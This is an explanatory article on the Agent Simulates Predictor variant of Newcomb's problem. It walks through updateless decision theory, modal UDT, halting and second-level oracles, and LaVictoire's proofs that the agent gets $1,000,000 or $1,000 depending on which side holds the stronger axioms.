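# Agent Simulates Predictor with Oracles at Two Levels

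## What is the Agent Simulates Predictor problem?

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts someone's choice and sets out money accordingly. In ASP, the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast before choosing, and this leaves it with less money than a weaker agent would get. Gary Drescher, a contributor to decision theory on the forum LessWrong, posed the problem in 2010 as a difficulty for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed. Around 2015, Patrick LaVictoire used an idea of Jessica Taylor's to build a short mathematical model of ASP in *Agent Simulates Predictor Using Second-Level Oracles*. The agent in that model earns $1,000,000 in one arrangement and $1,000 when the agent and predictor swap computing power.

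### Newcomb's problem

A predictor, usually called Omega, studies an agent and then sets out two boxes. The open box always holds $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will take both. The agent then chooses. Taking only the closed box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. The agent and Omega are programs, written A and Ω. A()=1 means that A returns 1, which stands for one-boxing, and A()=2 stands for two-boxing. Omega's corresponding predictions are Ω()=1 and Ω()=2.

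| | Omega predicts one-boxing, Ω()=1 | Omega predicts two-boxing, Ω()=2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes, A()=1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes, A()=2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. But if Omega predicts well, one-boxers nearly always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Causal decision theory compares acts by their effects, so it recommends taking both boxes because the money is already in place. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it compares acts by what they are evidence for.

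Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969, and 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus, as Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal's answer depends on how the predictor works. Against a predictor that uses statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories, Neal would take both boxes. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that someone who might be the simulation should take one box. The method of prediction also matters in ASP, but there the agent simulates the predictor.

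### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code and a string containing all its memories and observations, and it must return an output. Every program that calls the algorithm with that input will receive the output it chooses. If a program calls a different routine that always gives the same answer as the algorithm, the choice also determines what that routine returns, through logic alone and without any signal passing between them. Dai's agent weighs all these consequences and returns the output it likes best.

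In Newcomb's problem, this favours one-boxing, at least when Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. The copy and the original must return the same number, so A()=1 implies Ω()=1.

Dai's agent is called "updateless" because it does not explicitly revise its probabilities after seeing something, as a standard Bayesian agent does before choosing. The difference matters in a case called counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100 and Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays out $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it keeps its money. Dai's agent still assigns each side of the coin a probability of one half. If Omega's predictions are reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100.

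No real agent can see all the logical consequences of its choice, so Dai's 2009 proposal assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that assigns them probabilities, but leaves open how that subroutine works. In ASP, the agent is no longer uncertain about one of these mathematical questions, namely what Omega will predict.

### Drescher's version

Drescher stipulated that Omega relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. He also stipulated that the agent runs UDT and can simulate Omega in full.

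The agent can reproduce Omega's reasoning, so it can work out what Omega predicts. It then assigns probability 1 to either Ω()=1 or Ω()=2, and conditioning on anything, including its own choice, leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. The agent therefore treats the contents of the closed box as independent of its output. It compares the two payoffs in a single column of the table, where two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

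Omega cannot follow the agent's computation step by step, but it can follow the argument in the last paragraph, which requires knowing only that the agent runs UDT and will simulate its predictor. Omega therefore deduces that the agent will two-box and leaves the closed box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows Omega predicting two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. Neither has made a factual mistake, but an agent whose decision theory did not lead it to two-box here, and that Omega could recognise as such, would have received $1,000,000.

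The problem grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Dai had described a one-shot game between two UDT agents, one with 10^100 computation steps and the other with far more. While deriving the consequences of its options, the faster agent is likely to prove what the slower one will do by simulating it, and it then defects. Drescher reduced cases of this kind, which he credited to Dai and others, to a problem with a single agent.

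Drescher posed the problem, which challenges Dai's theory, in April 2010 on a private mailing list called the "decision theory workshop". Dai later reposted some of the list's messages in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, and one dated 12 April already refers to "Gary's problem". Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, made the problem public by listing ASP second among five open problems in the comments under *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a post of 14 November 2010. On 19 May 2011 Slepnev published Drescher's full statement, together with a formal model.

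A reader of the 2010 list asked why the agent doesn't just decline to simulate Omega. Slepnev replied that the aim was a general theory that gets this case right without a special rule, and the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". Dai's variant from April 2010 isolates the problem of when to stop. Omega simulates the agent exactly, for 10^100 steps, and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has one-boxed by then. The real agent gets 10^200 free steps, but if it deliberates too long, it loses the million even if it one-boxes in the end. Dai was not sure that UDT fails here for the same reason as in Drescher's problem.

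### Proofs, soundness and oracles

Drescher's statement uses loose terms such as "high-level understanding". The formal models replace them with provability, which takes a few ideas from logic.

An axiom system is a list of starting statements, called axioms, with rules for deriving more. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for whole numbers, includes the axioms x+0=x and x+s(y)=s(x+y), where s(y) is the number after y. A proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. For example, s(0)+s(0) = s(s(0)+0) = s(s(0)) proves that 1+1=2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a computer can go through all possible proofs one by one. Numbers can also encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements such as "A returns 1".

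A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Adding the axiom 0=1 to PA would make it inconsistent, because PA proves that 0≠1. An inconsistent system proves every statement. LaVictoire expresses the consistency of PA as a claim about numbers, namely that no natural number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore produces a system that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

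A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines, for any program, whether the program ever halts. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can do this in every case. The oracle can also determine whether PA proves a statement such as "A()=1", when applied to a program that searches PA's proofs and halts if it finds one of that statement. If the oracle reports that the program never halts, PA has no such proof. Without the oracle, the search would run forever without establishing this.

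### How a proof-searching agent decides

In the formal versions of UDT, the world is a program U() that returns the agent's payoff, and the agent is a program A() inside it. The agent has the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a payoff u such that PA proves A()=a → U()=u, and it takes the action with the best payoff. Benja Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) gives nearly the smallest possible example. The world returns 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 otherwise. The agent asks the oracle whether PA proves A()=a1 → U()=10. PA proves this directly from the source code of U, so the agent takes a1.

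The difficulty comes from how logic defines the arrow in "if P then Q". The conditional is false only when P is true and Q is false, so whenever P is false it is vacuously true. A deterministic agent takes exactly one action, so every conditional about its other actions is vacuously true. In Slepnev's example, it is true that if the agent had chosen differently, Santa would have appeared. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the underlying puzzle as how to construct a counterfactual world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't do, and add that no satisfactory theory of this yet exists.

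Vacuous truths harm a proof-searching agent only when they are provable. Suppose PA proves A()≠1. Then it also proves A()=1 → U()=0, A()=1 → U()=5, and so on for every payoff. Suppose also that an agent in Newcomb's problem accepts the first payoff it can prove for each action. If it first finds proofs of A()=1 → U()=0 and A()=2 → U()=1,000, it two-boxes. This makes A()=1 false and A()=1 → U()=0 true, so PA has proved nothing false, but the agent gets $999,000 less than it would have by one-boxing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this kind of failure in the five-and-ten problem and links it to an agent knowing its own action before it acts, which is hard to avoid for an agent that can reason about itself as part of the world.

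### The halting-oracle agent of 2011

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presented a way around this, worked out with Vladimir Nesov. In an earlier formalization, the agent searched only for proofs up to some maximum length. Slepnev disliked this limit because it was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program. An agent with an oracle doesn't need the limit.

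1. If PA proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov had formulated it earlier that year: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If a theorem of PA rules out one of the agent's actions, the agent takes that action and so makes the theorem false. If PA is sound, it has no false theorems, so no theorem rules out any of the agent's actions and the agent never has to apply the rule.

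In U, the program for ordinary Newcomb, Omega predicts by calling A(). One line runs A() and fills the closed box if the answer is 1, and a later line runs A() again and pays out. Slepnev's proof that the agent one-boxes assumes that PA is sound and has two parts.

PA proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. Both follow from the text of U, without any analysis of A. If A() is 1, the closed box is full and the agent takes it. If A() is 2, the closed box is empty and the agent gets the $1,000 from the open one.

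PA also proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved A()=1 → U()=42. It also proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, and U() cannot equal both numbers, so PA would prove A()≠1. Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, and PA would have proved something false, against the assumption. The same reasoning covers A()=2. (If PA ruled out both actions, the agent would return whichever it checked first, and that too would falsify a theorem.)

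Step 1 therefore finds nothing. Step 2 finds that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so step 3 returns 1 and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

The post at first said that a stray proof would make the system inconsistent, and Slepnev changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. A theorem A()≠1 is false if the agent returns 1, but it makes PA inconsistent only if PA also proves A()=1, which is not guaranteed. PA also cannot prove that it proves no other payoffs. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA fails to prove something would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do by Gödel's theorem. The conclusion that the agent one-boxes therefore depends on an assumption made from outside PA.

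### Modal UDT

Three years later, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), Slepnev restated the agent in provability logic, which has a symbol □ for "PA proves that". The result is modal UDT, the decision procedure in LaVictoire's model. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst. With Newcomb's payoffs, it first looks for an action that PA proves yields $1,001,000, then repeats the search for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the first action it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action, which is two-boxing in LaVictoire's treatment.

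The code no longer includes the chicken rule, though *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* still distinguishes a "chicken-playing" form of modal UDT from this "descending-search-order" form. The search order serves the same purpose as the rule. If PA proved A()≠1, it would also prove A()=1 → U()=1,001,000. The agent would find that conditional in its first pass and one-box, unless it had already found a proof that two-boxing implies the same payoff. PA can still prove some vacuous conditionals. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, Fallenstein pointed out that an agent choosing between outcomes worth 5 and 10 may provably take the 10, in which case PA also proves that the other action would have yielded 10. This is harmless because the agent already gets the best available outcome.

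Modal UDT also one-boxes in ordinary Newcomb. If PA proved that either action yields $1,001,000, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take that action, because the definition of U implies a different payoff. But the agent would take the action on finding the first proof, so PA would be unsound. For the same reason, PA can't prove that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. The first proof the agent can find is that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

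All of this depends on the line of U that computes the prediction by calling A(). That line makes "if the agent one-boxes, Omega predicts it" trivial to prove in PA. In ASP, Omega is a separate program that reasons about the agent in general terms, so the agent has to prove the connection. Slepnev explained in the 2010 thread why the UDT agents of the time could not do this. The agent would have to know that it will use only a small fraction of its computing power to search for the proof, and it doesn't know this while it is still searching.

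## How can the agent and the predictor each be stronger than the other?

In the formal models of ASP, the agent has more computing power than Omega, so it can work out Omega's forecast by following Omega's computation. Omega needs a different advantage to forecast a more powerful agent, so the models give it stronger axioms, which let it prove general facts about the agent's reasoning.

### A limited search in ZFC and an unlimited search in PA

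LaVictoire used this device before the oracle model, in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The stronger axioms there are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves everything PA proves about whole numbers and also proves that PA is sound. One side searches all ZFC proofs of length up to N, and the other searches all PA proofs, however long. In the arrangement LaVictoire calls Agent Trusts Predictor, the agent does the ZFC search and Omega does the PA search, and in ASP they swap.

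The side with PA can work out what the side with ZFC does, even though PA's axioms are weaker. There are only finitely many ZFC proofs of length up to N, so the search through them ends, and a proof in PA can reproduce it step by step. The PA proof only has to show what the search finds, so it doesn't need the axioms of ZFC.

The side with ZFC has no room to copy an unlimited search. It relies on a lemma instead. Suppose that an algorithm A() returns either 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a proof of length about log(N) that A() returns within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of length about log(N) that

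A()=1 if and only if PA proves A()=1.

The logarithm of N is roughly the number of digits in N. A billion has ten digits, so if N is large, a proof of this length fits easily under the limit.

Both directions of the lemma have short proofs in ZFC. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it has a short proof that if PA proves A()=1, then A()=1. Conversely, A() halts, so if A()=1, there is a PA proof of this that lists the program's execution trace, the states it passes through, up to the final output. ZFC can show that this PA proof exists with a short general argument, without writing out the trace.

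LaVictoire estimated that the trace takes at most CN steps of proof, for some constant C. A reader replied that the obvious proof is longer when measured in symbols, because each line has to describe the program's memory, which can grow with every step. N lines could then take on the order of N² symbols. The estimate also assumes that the program runs for about N steps, but checking every ZFC proof of length up to N takes exponentially many. The lemma still holds, because the PA search has no length limit and ZFC needs only a short proof that the program halts.

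### Slepnev's model of 2011

Slepnev commented under LaVictoire's post that its ASP case looked very similar to a 2011 model. LaVictoire agreed, and admitted quoting from Slepnev's post without reading its second half. An edit dated 19 May 2015 credits Slepnev.

*Example decision theory problem*, the post in which Slepnev published Drescher's statement, gives a formal model in which the agent and Omega both search for proofs up to a length limit. The agent's limit is so much higher than Omega's that the agent can simulate Omega and prove what Omega predicts. Omega has what Slepnev called an "epistemic advantage", an extra axiom which states that the agent's proof system is consistent.

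Omega can use this axiom to predict the agent. Let X be the amount in the closed box. Omega can prove that the agent will learn X by simulation and will therefore find proofs that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X+1,000. The agent would one-box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing pays more than X+1,000. The agent's system would then have proved two different payoffs for an action the agent actually takes, so it would be inconsistent. Omega's extra axiom rules this out, so Omega predicts two-boxing.

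A reader of the 2011 post suggested that Omega's advantage is unfair, but added that a matching axiom for the agent would make both systems inconsistent. To see why, take two ordinary axiom systems S and T, and suppose that S has the axiom "T is consistent" and T has the axiom "S is consistent". S can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that S is inconsistent. Then some finite proof in S ends in a contradiction.
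2. T can check that proof, so T proves that S is inconsistent.
3. T also has the axiom that S is consistent, so T is inconsistent.
4. But T is consistent, by S's own axiom. So S is consistent after all.

S has now proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do. The same argument works for T. So if two ordinary systems like these are consistent, only one of them can have an axiom stating that the other is consistent.

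### Why use oracles?

LaVictoire describes a trade-off between realistic examples and tractable proofs. The most realistic version gives both sides a limit on proof length, one much higher than the other, as in Slepnev's model. The post with ZFC and PA removes the limit on one side only. That side has to move on to its next question when no proof exists, so it already needs a halting oracle.

The oracle model removes the remaining limit. With no limits, all that matters is whether a proof exists, so there is no need to estimate log(N), require that N be large enough, or argue about how many symbols a trace takes. The idea was Jessica Taylor's. Benja Fallenstein had it on a backlog of forum topics and asked LaVictoire to write it up.

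Without the limit, though, the side with ZFC has a halting oracle, which it can use to find out whether ZFC proves a statement at all. Its opponent has to be able to work out the answers, and PA is no longer enough. If ZFC proves the statement, PA can confirm this by checking the proof. If ZFC doesn't, the search for a proof runs forever, and no finite part of the search shows that it will never succeed. The opponent therefore needs a stronger system that includes the true statements saying that such a search never succeeds.

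### Π1 statements and PA+Π1

A Π1 statement has the form "for every whole number n, ψ(n)", where ψ(n) is a property that a finite check can settle for any given n. Formally, ψ may contain only bounded quantifiers, such as "for every k below n" or "for some k below n". Whether n is prime is a property of this sort, because one only has to try the numbers below n as divisors. These are all Π1 statements:

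- Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).
- PA is consistent: no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.
- Program P never halts: for every n, P is still running after n steps.
- ZFC does not prove s: no number encodes a ZFC proof of s.

The negation of a Π1 statement is a claim that some number fails the check, for example that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, or that P halts after some number of steps. Claims of provability also take this form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, "PA proves s" means that some number p codes a correct proof of s from the axioms of PA.

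If a Π1 statement is false, its negation has a witness, a particular number that fails the check, and PA can prove the negation by checking that number. A true Π1 statement is a claim about infinitely many numbers, and PA may be unable to prove it, as with the consistency of PA.

PA+Π1 fills this gap by adding every true Π1 statement to PA as an axiom. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π1, and a proof can use it without justification.

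Proofs in PA+Π1 are still finite, but an ordinary program can't check all of them, because it can't always tell whether a Π1 statement that a proof uses as an axiom is true. A program with a halting oracle can test a statement of the form "for every n, ψ(n)" by checking whether a search that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first number for which ψ fails, ever halts. The statement is true exactly when the search never halts. LaVictoire therefore suggests thinking of PA+Π1 as a formal system that can call a halting oracle.

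Deciding whether PA+Π1 proves a given statement is harder than checking a proof. One can search through proofs, using the halting oracle to check each one, but the search never ends if there is no proof. Turing's argument about ordinary programs also applies to programs that use a halting oracle, so none of them can decide, in every case, whether a program with the same oracle halts. A second-level oracle can, so it can tell whether PA+Π1 proves a statement.

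| System | What it takes to check a proof | What it takes to decide whether a proof exists |
|---|---|---|
| PA or ZFC | An ordinary program | A halting oracle |
| PA+Π1 | A program with a halting oracle | A second-level oracle |

In the oracle model, then, one side has a halting oracle for ZFC, and the other has a second-level oracle for PA+Π1.

### The lemma

The side with the halting oracle chooses its output by asking a fixed, finite set of questions about what ZFC proves. In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT asks at most eight, one for each pairing of an action with a payoff. The answer to each question is "no" if a certain Π1 statement is true and "yes" if it is false. The claim that this side returns 1 is therefore a propositional combination of Π1 statements, meaning that it can be built from Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not".

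LaVictoire's lemma covers every statement φ of this kind. It states that ZFC proves the following equivalence:

φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ.

ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is correct about φ, even though ZFC may be unable to prove φ or its negation. The two theories therefore may not prove the same combinations.

**ZFC proves that if PA+Π1 proves φ, then φ is true.** ZFC can define the set of whole numbers and truth for arithmetic statements about them. It proves that each axiom of PA is true. The added Π1 axioms are true by definition, and the rules of logic derive only true statements from true statements.

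This direction needs the stronger axioms because PA can't prove the same guarantee about itself. By Löb's theorem (also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), PA proves "if PA proves B, then B" only when it already proves B.

**If φ is true, then PA+Π1 proves it.** Any propositional combination of Π1 statements can be rewritten in disjunctive normal form, as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative consists of Π1 statements and negations of Π1 statements joined by "and". If φ is true, at least one alternative is true, and so is every part of it.

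1. Each Π1 statement in that alternative is true, so it is an axiom of PA+Π1.
2. Each negation in it is true, so it has a witness, and PA proves the negation by checking that number.
3. PA+Π1 joins these parts with "and" to prove the alternative, and φ follows.

ZFC can carry out this argument without proving which alternative is true. It proves that PA+Π1 has a proof of whichever one holds.

For example, let φ be "PA is consistent, and some number above 1 equals the sum of its smaller divisors". The first half is a Π1 statement, and the second half is the negation of the Π1 statement "no number above 1 equals the sum of its smaller divisors". φ has only one alternative, so it needs no rearranging.

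PA is consistent, so the first half is an axiom of PA+Π1. PA proves the second half with the witness 6, since checking each number below 6 shows that only 1, 2 and 3 divide it, and they add up to 6. So PA+Π1 proves φ. PA alone cannot prove φ, because φ implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

The lemma also applies to the negation of φ, because that is also a propositional combination of Π1 statements. So PA+Π1 proves φ if φ is true and proves its negation if φ is false. A second-level oracle for PA+Π1 can therefore always determine what the side with the halting oracle will do, and ZFC proves that the oracle's answer is correct.

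The lemma doesn't extend to every statement of arithmetic. For example, it fails for "PA+Π1 is consistent", which means that every proof of a contradiction from PA and Π1 statements uses at least one false Π1 statement. A Π1 statement is false when some number fails its check, so the claim has the form "for every m there is an n". It is true, but PA+Π1 can't prove it, because Gödel's argument also applies to PA+Π1 when a halting oracle checks the proofs.

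### Each system proves the other consistent

ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound and therefore consistent, which PA+Π1 can't prove about itself.

In the other direction, "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement, so if it is true, it is an axiom of PA+Π1. ZFC can't prove it if ZFC is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. So if ZFC is consistent, each system proves something that the other doesn't.

S and T were both inconsistent because each proved the other consistent. That argument doesn't apply here. Like Gödel's second theorem in its usual form, it requires systems whose axioms a program can list, and no program can list the axioms of PA+Π1. If one could, we could solve the halting problem for any program P by running P and the listing program side by side until either P halts or "P never halts" appears on the list.

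That argument does not let ZFC prove its own consistency. ZFC can prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, PA+Π1 proves that it is. To get a contradiction, ZFC must also prove that "ZFC is consistent" is an axiom of PA+Π1. But the statement is an axiom only if it is true, so ZFC would have to prove its own consistency first.

PA+Π1 can't use the argument either. It would need to prove that if PA+Π1 were inconsistent, ZFC would prove the inconsistency. But a proof of a contradiction in PA+Π1 might use Π1 axioms that ZFC can't prove, so ZFC might be unable to confirm that the proof is valid.

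### A weaker substitute for ZFC

The model doesn't need all of set theory. LaVictoire mentions PA+Sound(PA) as an alternative, partly because "Π1" has a separate meaning in set theory that could cause confusion. For every property φ, this system adds to PA the axiom that, for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n) holds. When φ(n) is "0=1", the axiom implies that PA is consistent.

LaVictoire notes that using this system would require proving that it, too, establishes the soundness of PA+Π1, but omits the proof, which is fairly short. Suppose PA+Π1 proves a statement B. The proof of B uses only finitely many Π1 axioms, which combine into a single true Π1 statement π, so PA alone proves "if π, then B". By Sound(PA), that conditional is true, and since π is true, so is B. The number n in the new axioms can encode π, so a single axiom covers every Π1 statement that a proof of B might use.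 The other half of the lemma needs only the ordinary arithmetic that PA already provides.

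## What do the agent and the predictor do in each arrangement?

In Agent Trusts Predictor, the agent has the halting oracle for ZFC and Omega has the second-level oracle for PA+Π1. In Agent Simulates Predictor, they swap oracles. Omega predicts correctly in both arrangements, but the agent does much better in Agent Trusts Predictor.

| | Agent Trusts Predictor | Agent Simulates Predictor |
|---|---|---|
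| Agent's axioms and oracle | ZFC, halting oracle | PA+Π1, second-level oracle |
| Omega's axioms and oracle | PA+Π1, second-level oracle | ZFC, halting oracle |
| Omega's action | Fills the closed box | Leaves the closed box empty |
| Agent's action | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

### The two programs

Omega asks its oracle whether its system proves A()=1. If so, it fills the closed box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, Omega instead looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, acts on whichever it finds first, and leaves the box empty if there is neither. The two rules can differ only if Omega's system proves both statements, which a consistent system can't do.

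The agent runs modal UDT on the proofs of its own system, checking payoffs from $1,001,000 down. Here "one-boxing yields $1,000,000" is short for the conditional A()=1 → U()=1,000,000.

The agent and Omega are defined in terms of each other, but neither program runs the other. The agent's query is about its payoff, which depends on Omega's prediction, which depends on what a system proves about the agent. What each program does depends on whether a certain sentence has a proof, and the sentence can describe that same program. For provability in PA, *A primer on provability logic* states that a self-referential definition of this kind has a solution as long as every reference to itself is inside a claim that something is provable, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

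### Agent Trusts Predictor

The agent is the side with the halting oracle here, so the lemma applies to "A()=1", and ZFC proves:

A()=1 if and only if PA+Π1 proves A()=1.

The right-hand side is Omega's condition for filling the box, so ZFC proves that A()=1 if and only if Ω()=1. Both programs always return 1 or 2, so ZFC also proves that A()=2 if and only if Ω()=2. In other words, ZFC proves that Omega is right, whatever the agent does. Together with the payoff table, this gives two theorems of ZFC:

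- One-boxing yields $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing yields $1,000.

The lemma does the work that the line calling A() did in ordinary Newcomb.

The agent will one-box if its search reaches the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Before that, it checks for a proof that either action yields $1,001,000, and it may also check for a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. Finding any of these proofs would end the search early.

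The argument of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* rules this out if ZFC is sound. The agent would take the action named in the first such proof. But ZFC also proves the right payoff for that action, so ZFC would falsely prove that the agent doesn't take it. The first proof the agent finds is therefore that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

So the agent one-boxes. By the lemma, PA+Π1 proves A()=1, so Omega fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

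### Is the consistency of ZFC enough?

The argument above assumes that ZFC is sound. LaVictoire's proof makes the weaker assumption that ZFC is consistent. It does not specify which action the agent asks about first at each payoff, but the order matters. The following check is not in LaVictoire's post.

Asking whether ZFC proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 amounts to asking whether it proves A()=1. ZFC proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, so if it also proved that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would prove that the agent doesn't two-box, which means A()=1. Conversely, if ZFC proves A()=1, then it proves, vacuously, that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 or any other amount. Likewise, asking whether ZFC proves that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 amounts to asking whether it proves A()=2.

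Suppose the agent asks about two-boxing first at each payoff. Its search then goes like this:

1. If ZFC proves A()=1, two-box.
2. Otherwise, if ZFC proves A()=2, one-box.
3. Otherwise, move on to $1,000,000. The question about two-boxing again amounts to whether ZFC proves A()=1, and the answer is still no. The question about one-boxing gets a yes, so one-box.

The agent two-boxes if ZFC proves A()=1, and one-boxes if it doesn't. So "A()=1" is true exactly when ZFC does not prove it, like Gödel's sentence "I am not provable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a sentence is equivalent to the consistency of the system it refers to, and here the equivalence has a short proof.

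If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A()=1, so the agent two-boxes. Conversely, suppose the agent two-boxes. Then ZFC proves A()=1. ZFC also proves that this proof exists and that an agent that finds it will two-box, so ZFC proves A()=2 and is inconsistent.

ZFC can carry out both halves itself, so it proves:

A()=1 if and only if ZFC is consistent.

With this order, the result requires only that ZFC be consistent. It would hold even if ZFC were consistent but proved the false statement that it is inconsistent. ZFC would then prove A()=2, and the agent would one-box at step 2 because of a false theorem. It would still get $1,000,000, because Omega's prediction depends only on what the agent does.

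Now suppose the agent asks about one-boxing first, as it would if it went through the actions in numerical order:

1. If ZFC proves A()=2, one-box.
2. Otherwise, if ZFC proves A()=1, two-box.
3. Otherwise, move on to $1,000,000, find the proof that one-boxing yields it, and one-box.

This agent two-boxes exactly when ZFC proves A()=1 but does not prove A()=2. That can happen only if ZFC proves its own inconsistency. Suppose ZFC proves A()=1. Since that proof can be checked mechanically, ZFC also proves that A()=1 is provable in ZFC. When A()=1 is provable, the agent one-boxes only if A()=2 is provable too. So ZFC proves that both statements are provable in ZFC, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent.

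The extra assumption is necessary. Suppose ZFC is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. An inconsistent ZFC would prove A()=2, and the agent would one-box at step 1. This reasoning works within ZFC, so ZFC proves A()=1. Because ZFC is consistent, it doesn't also prove A()=2, so the agent two-boxes at step 2. Omega predicts this correctly and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

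If ZFC is sound, and not merely consistent, it can't have this defect, so the agent gets its $1,000,000 in either order.

### What Omega can prove about the agent

The equivalence between A()=1 and the consistency of ZFC also shows how Omega predicts an agent whose axioms are stronger than Omega's. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the agent one-boxes. PA can prove the equivalence, because the proof uses only facts about finite proofs. PA+Π1 also has "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, so it proves A()=1. When the agent asks about two-boxing first, PA with this one extra axiom would be enough to predict it.

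Logicians have studied this advantage in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic due to Japaridze that has one symbol for provability in PA and another for a stronger kind of provability. One of its axioms is that if a statement is consistent with PA, then its consistency with PA is provable in the stronger sense.

Adding a few consistency axioms doesn't work for every decision problem, though. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a predictor that uses PA+100, which extends PA in a hundred steps, each adding the axiom that the system so far is consistent. The agent is a version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger system in the same sequence after each failed search, but never reaches PA+100.

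In one of the post's examples, the agent first looks for a proof that an action yields 10. It finds none and takes another action that yields 5. To predict this, PA+100 would have to prove that the first search fails. It can't, because it can't rule out that PA proves PA+100 inconsistent, in which case the search would succeed. In another example, the agent again takes an action that yields 5, while an agent that always took the other action would get 10. The post suggests giving the predictor every true statement up to some level of logical complexity. PA+Π1 does this for Π1 statements.

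### Agent Simulates Predictor

The agent now asks about proofs in PA+Π1, and Omega asks about proofs in ZFC. The lemma no longer covers the agent's action, because a claim that PA+Π1 proves something is generally neither a Π1 statement nor the negation of one. But it does cover Omega's prediction, because Ω()=2 is the Π1 statement that ZFC does not prove A()=1, and Ω()=1 is its negation.

ZFC therefore proves that, whichever prediction Omega makes, PA+Π1 proves that Omega makes it. ZFC also proves that PA+Π1 is sound. From these two facts, ZFC can prove what the agent does by considering two cases, a full box and an empty box.

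Suppose Omega fills the box. Then PA+Π1 proves Ω()=1, so by the payoff table it also proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. This is the highest payoff, so the agent will find the proof in its first pass and two-box, unless it first finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would one-box and, since PA+Π1 is sound, get $1,001,000. But one-boxing with a full box pays only $1,000,000, so there is no such proof, and the agent two-boxes.

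Now suppose that Omega leaves the box empty. Then PA+Π1 proves Ω()=2, and therefore that two-boxing yields $1,000. Before the agent reaches this proof, it asks whether there is a proof that either action yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and it may also ask whether there is a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000. If any of these proofs existed, the agent would act on the first one it found and, by soundness, get the payoff. But with an empty box, two-boxing yields only $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. So none of these proofs exist, and the agent two-boxes for $1,000.

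The agent two-boxes either way, whichever action it asks about first. Every step of the argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves A()=2. If ZFC is consistent, it does not also prove A()=1. Omega therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

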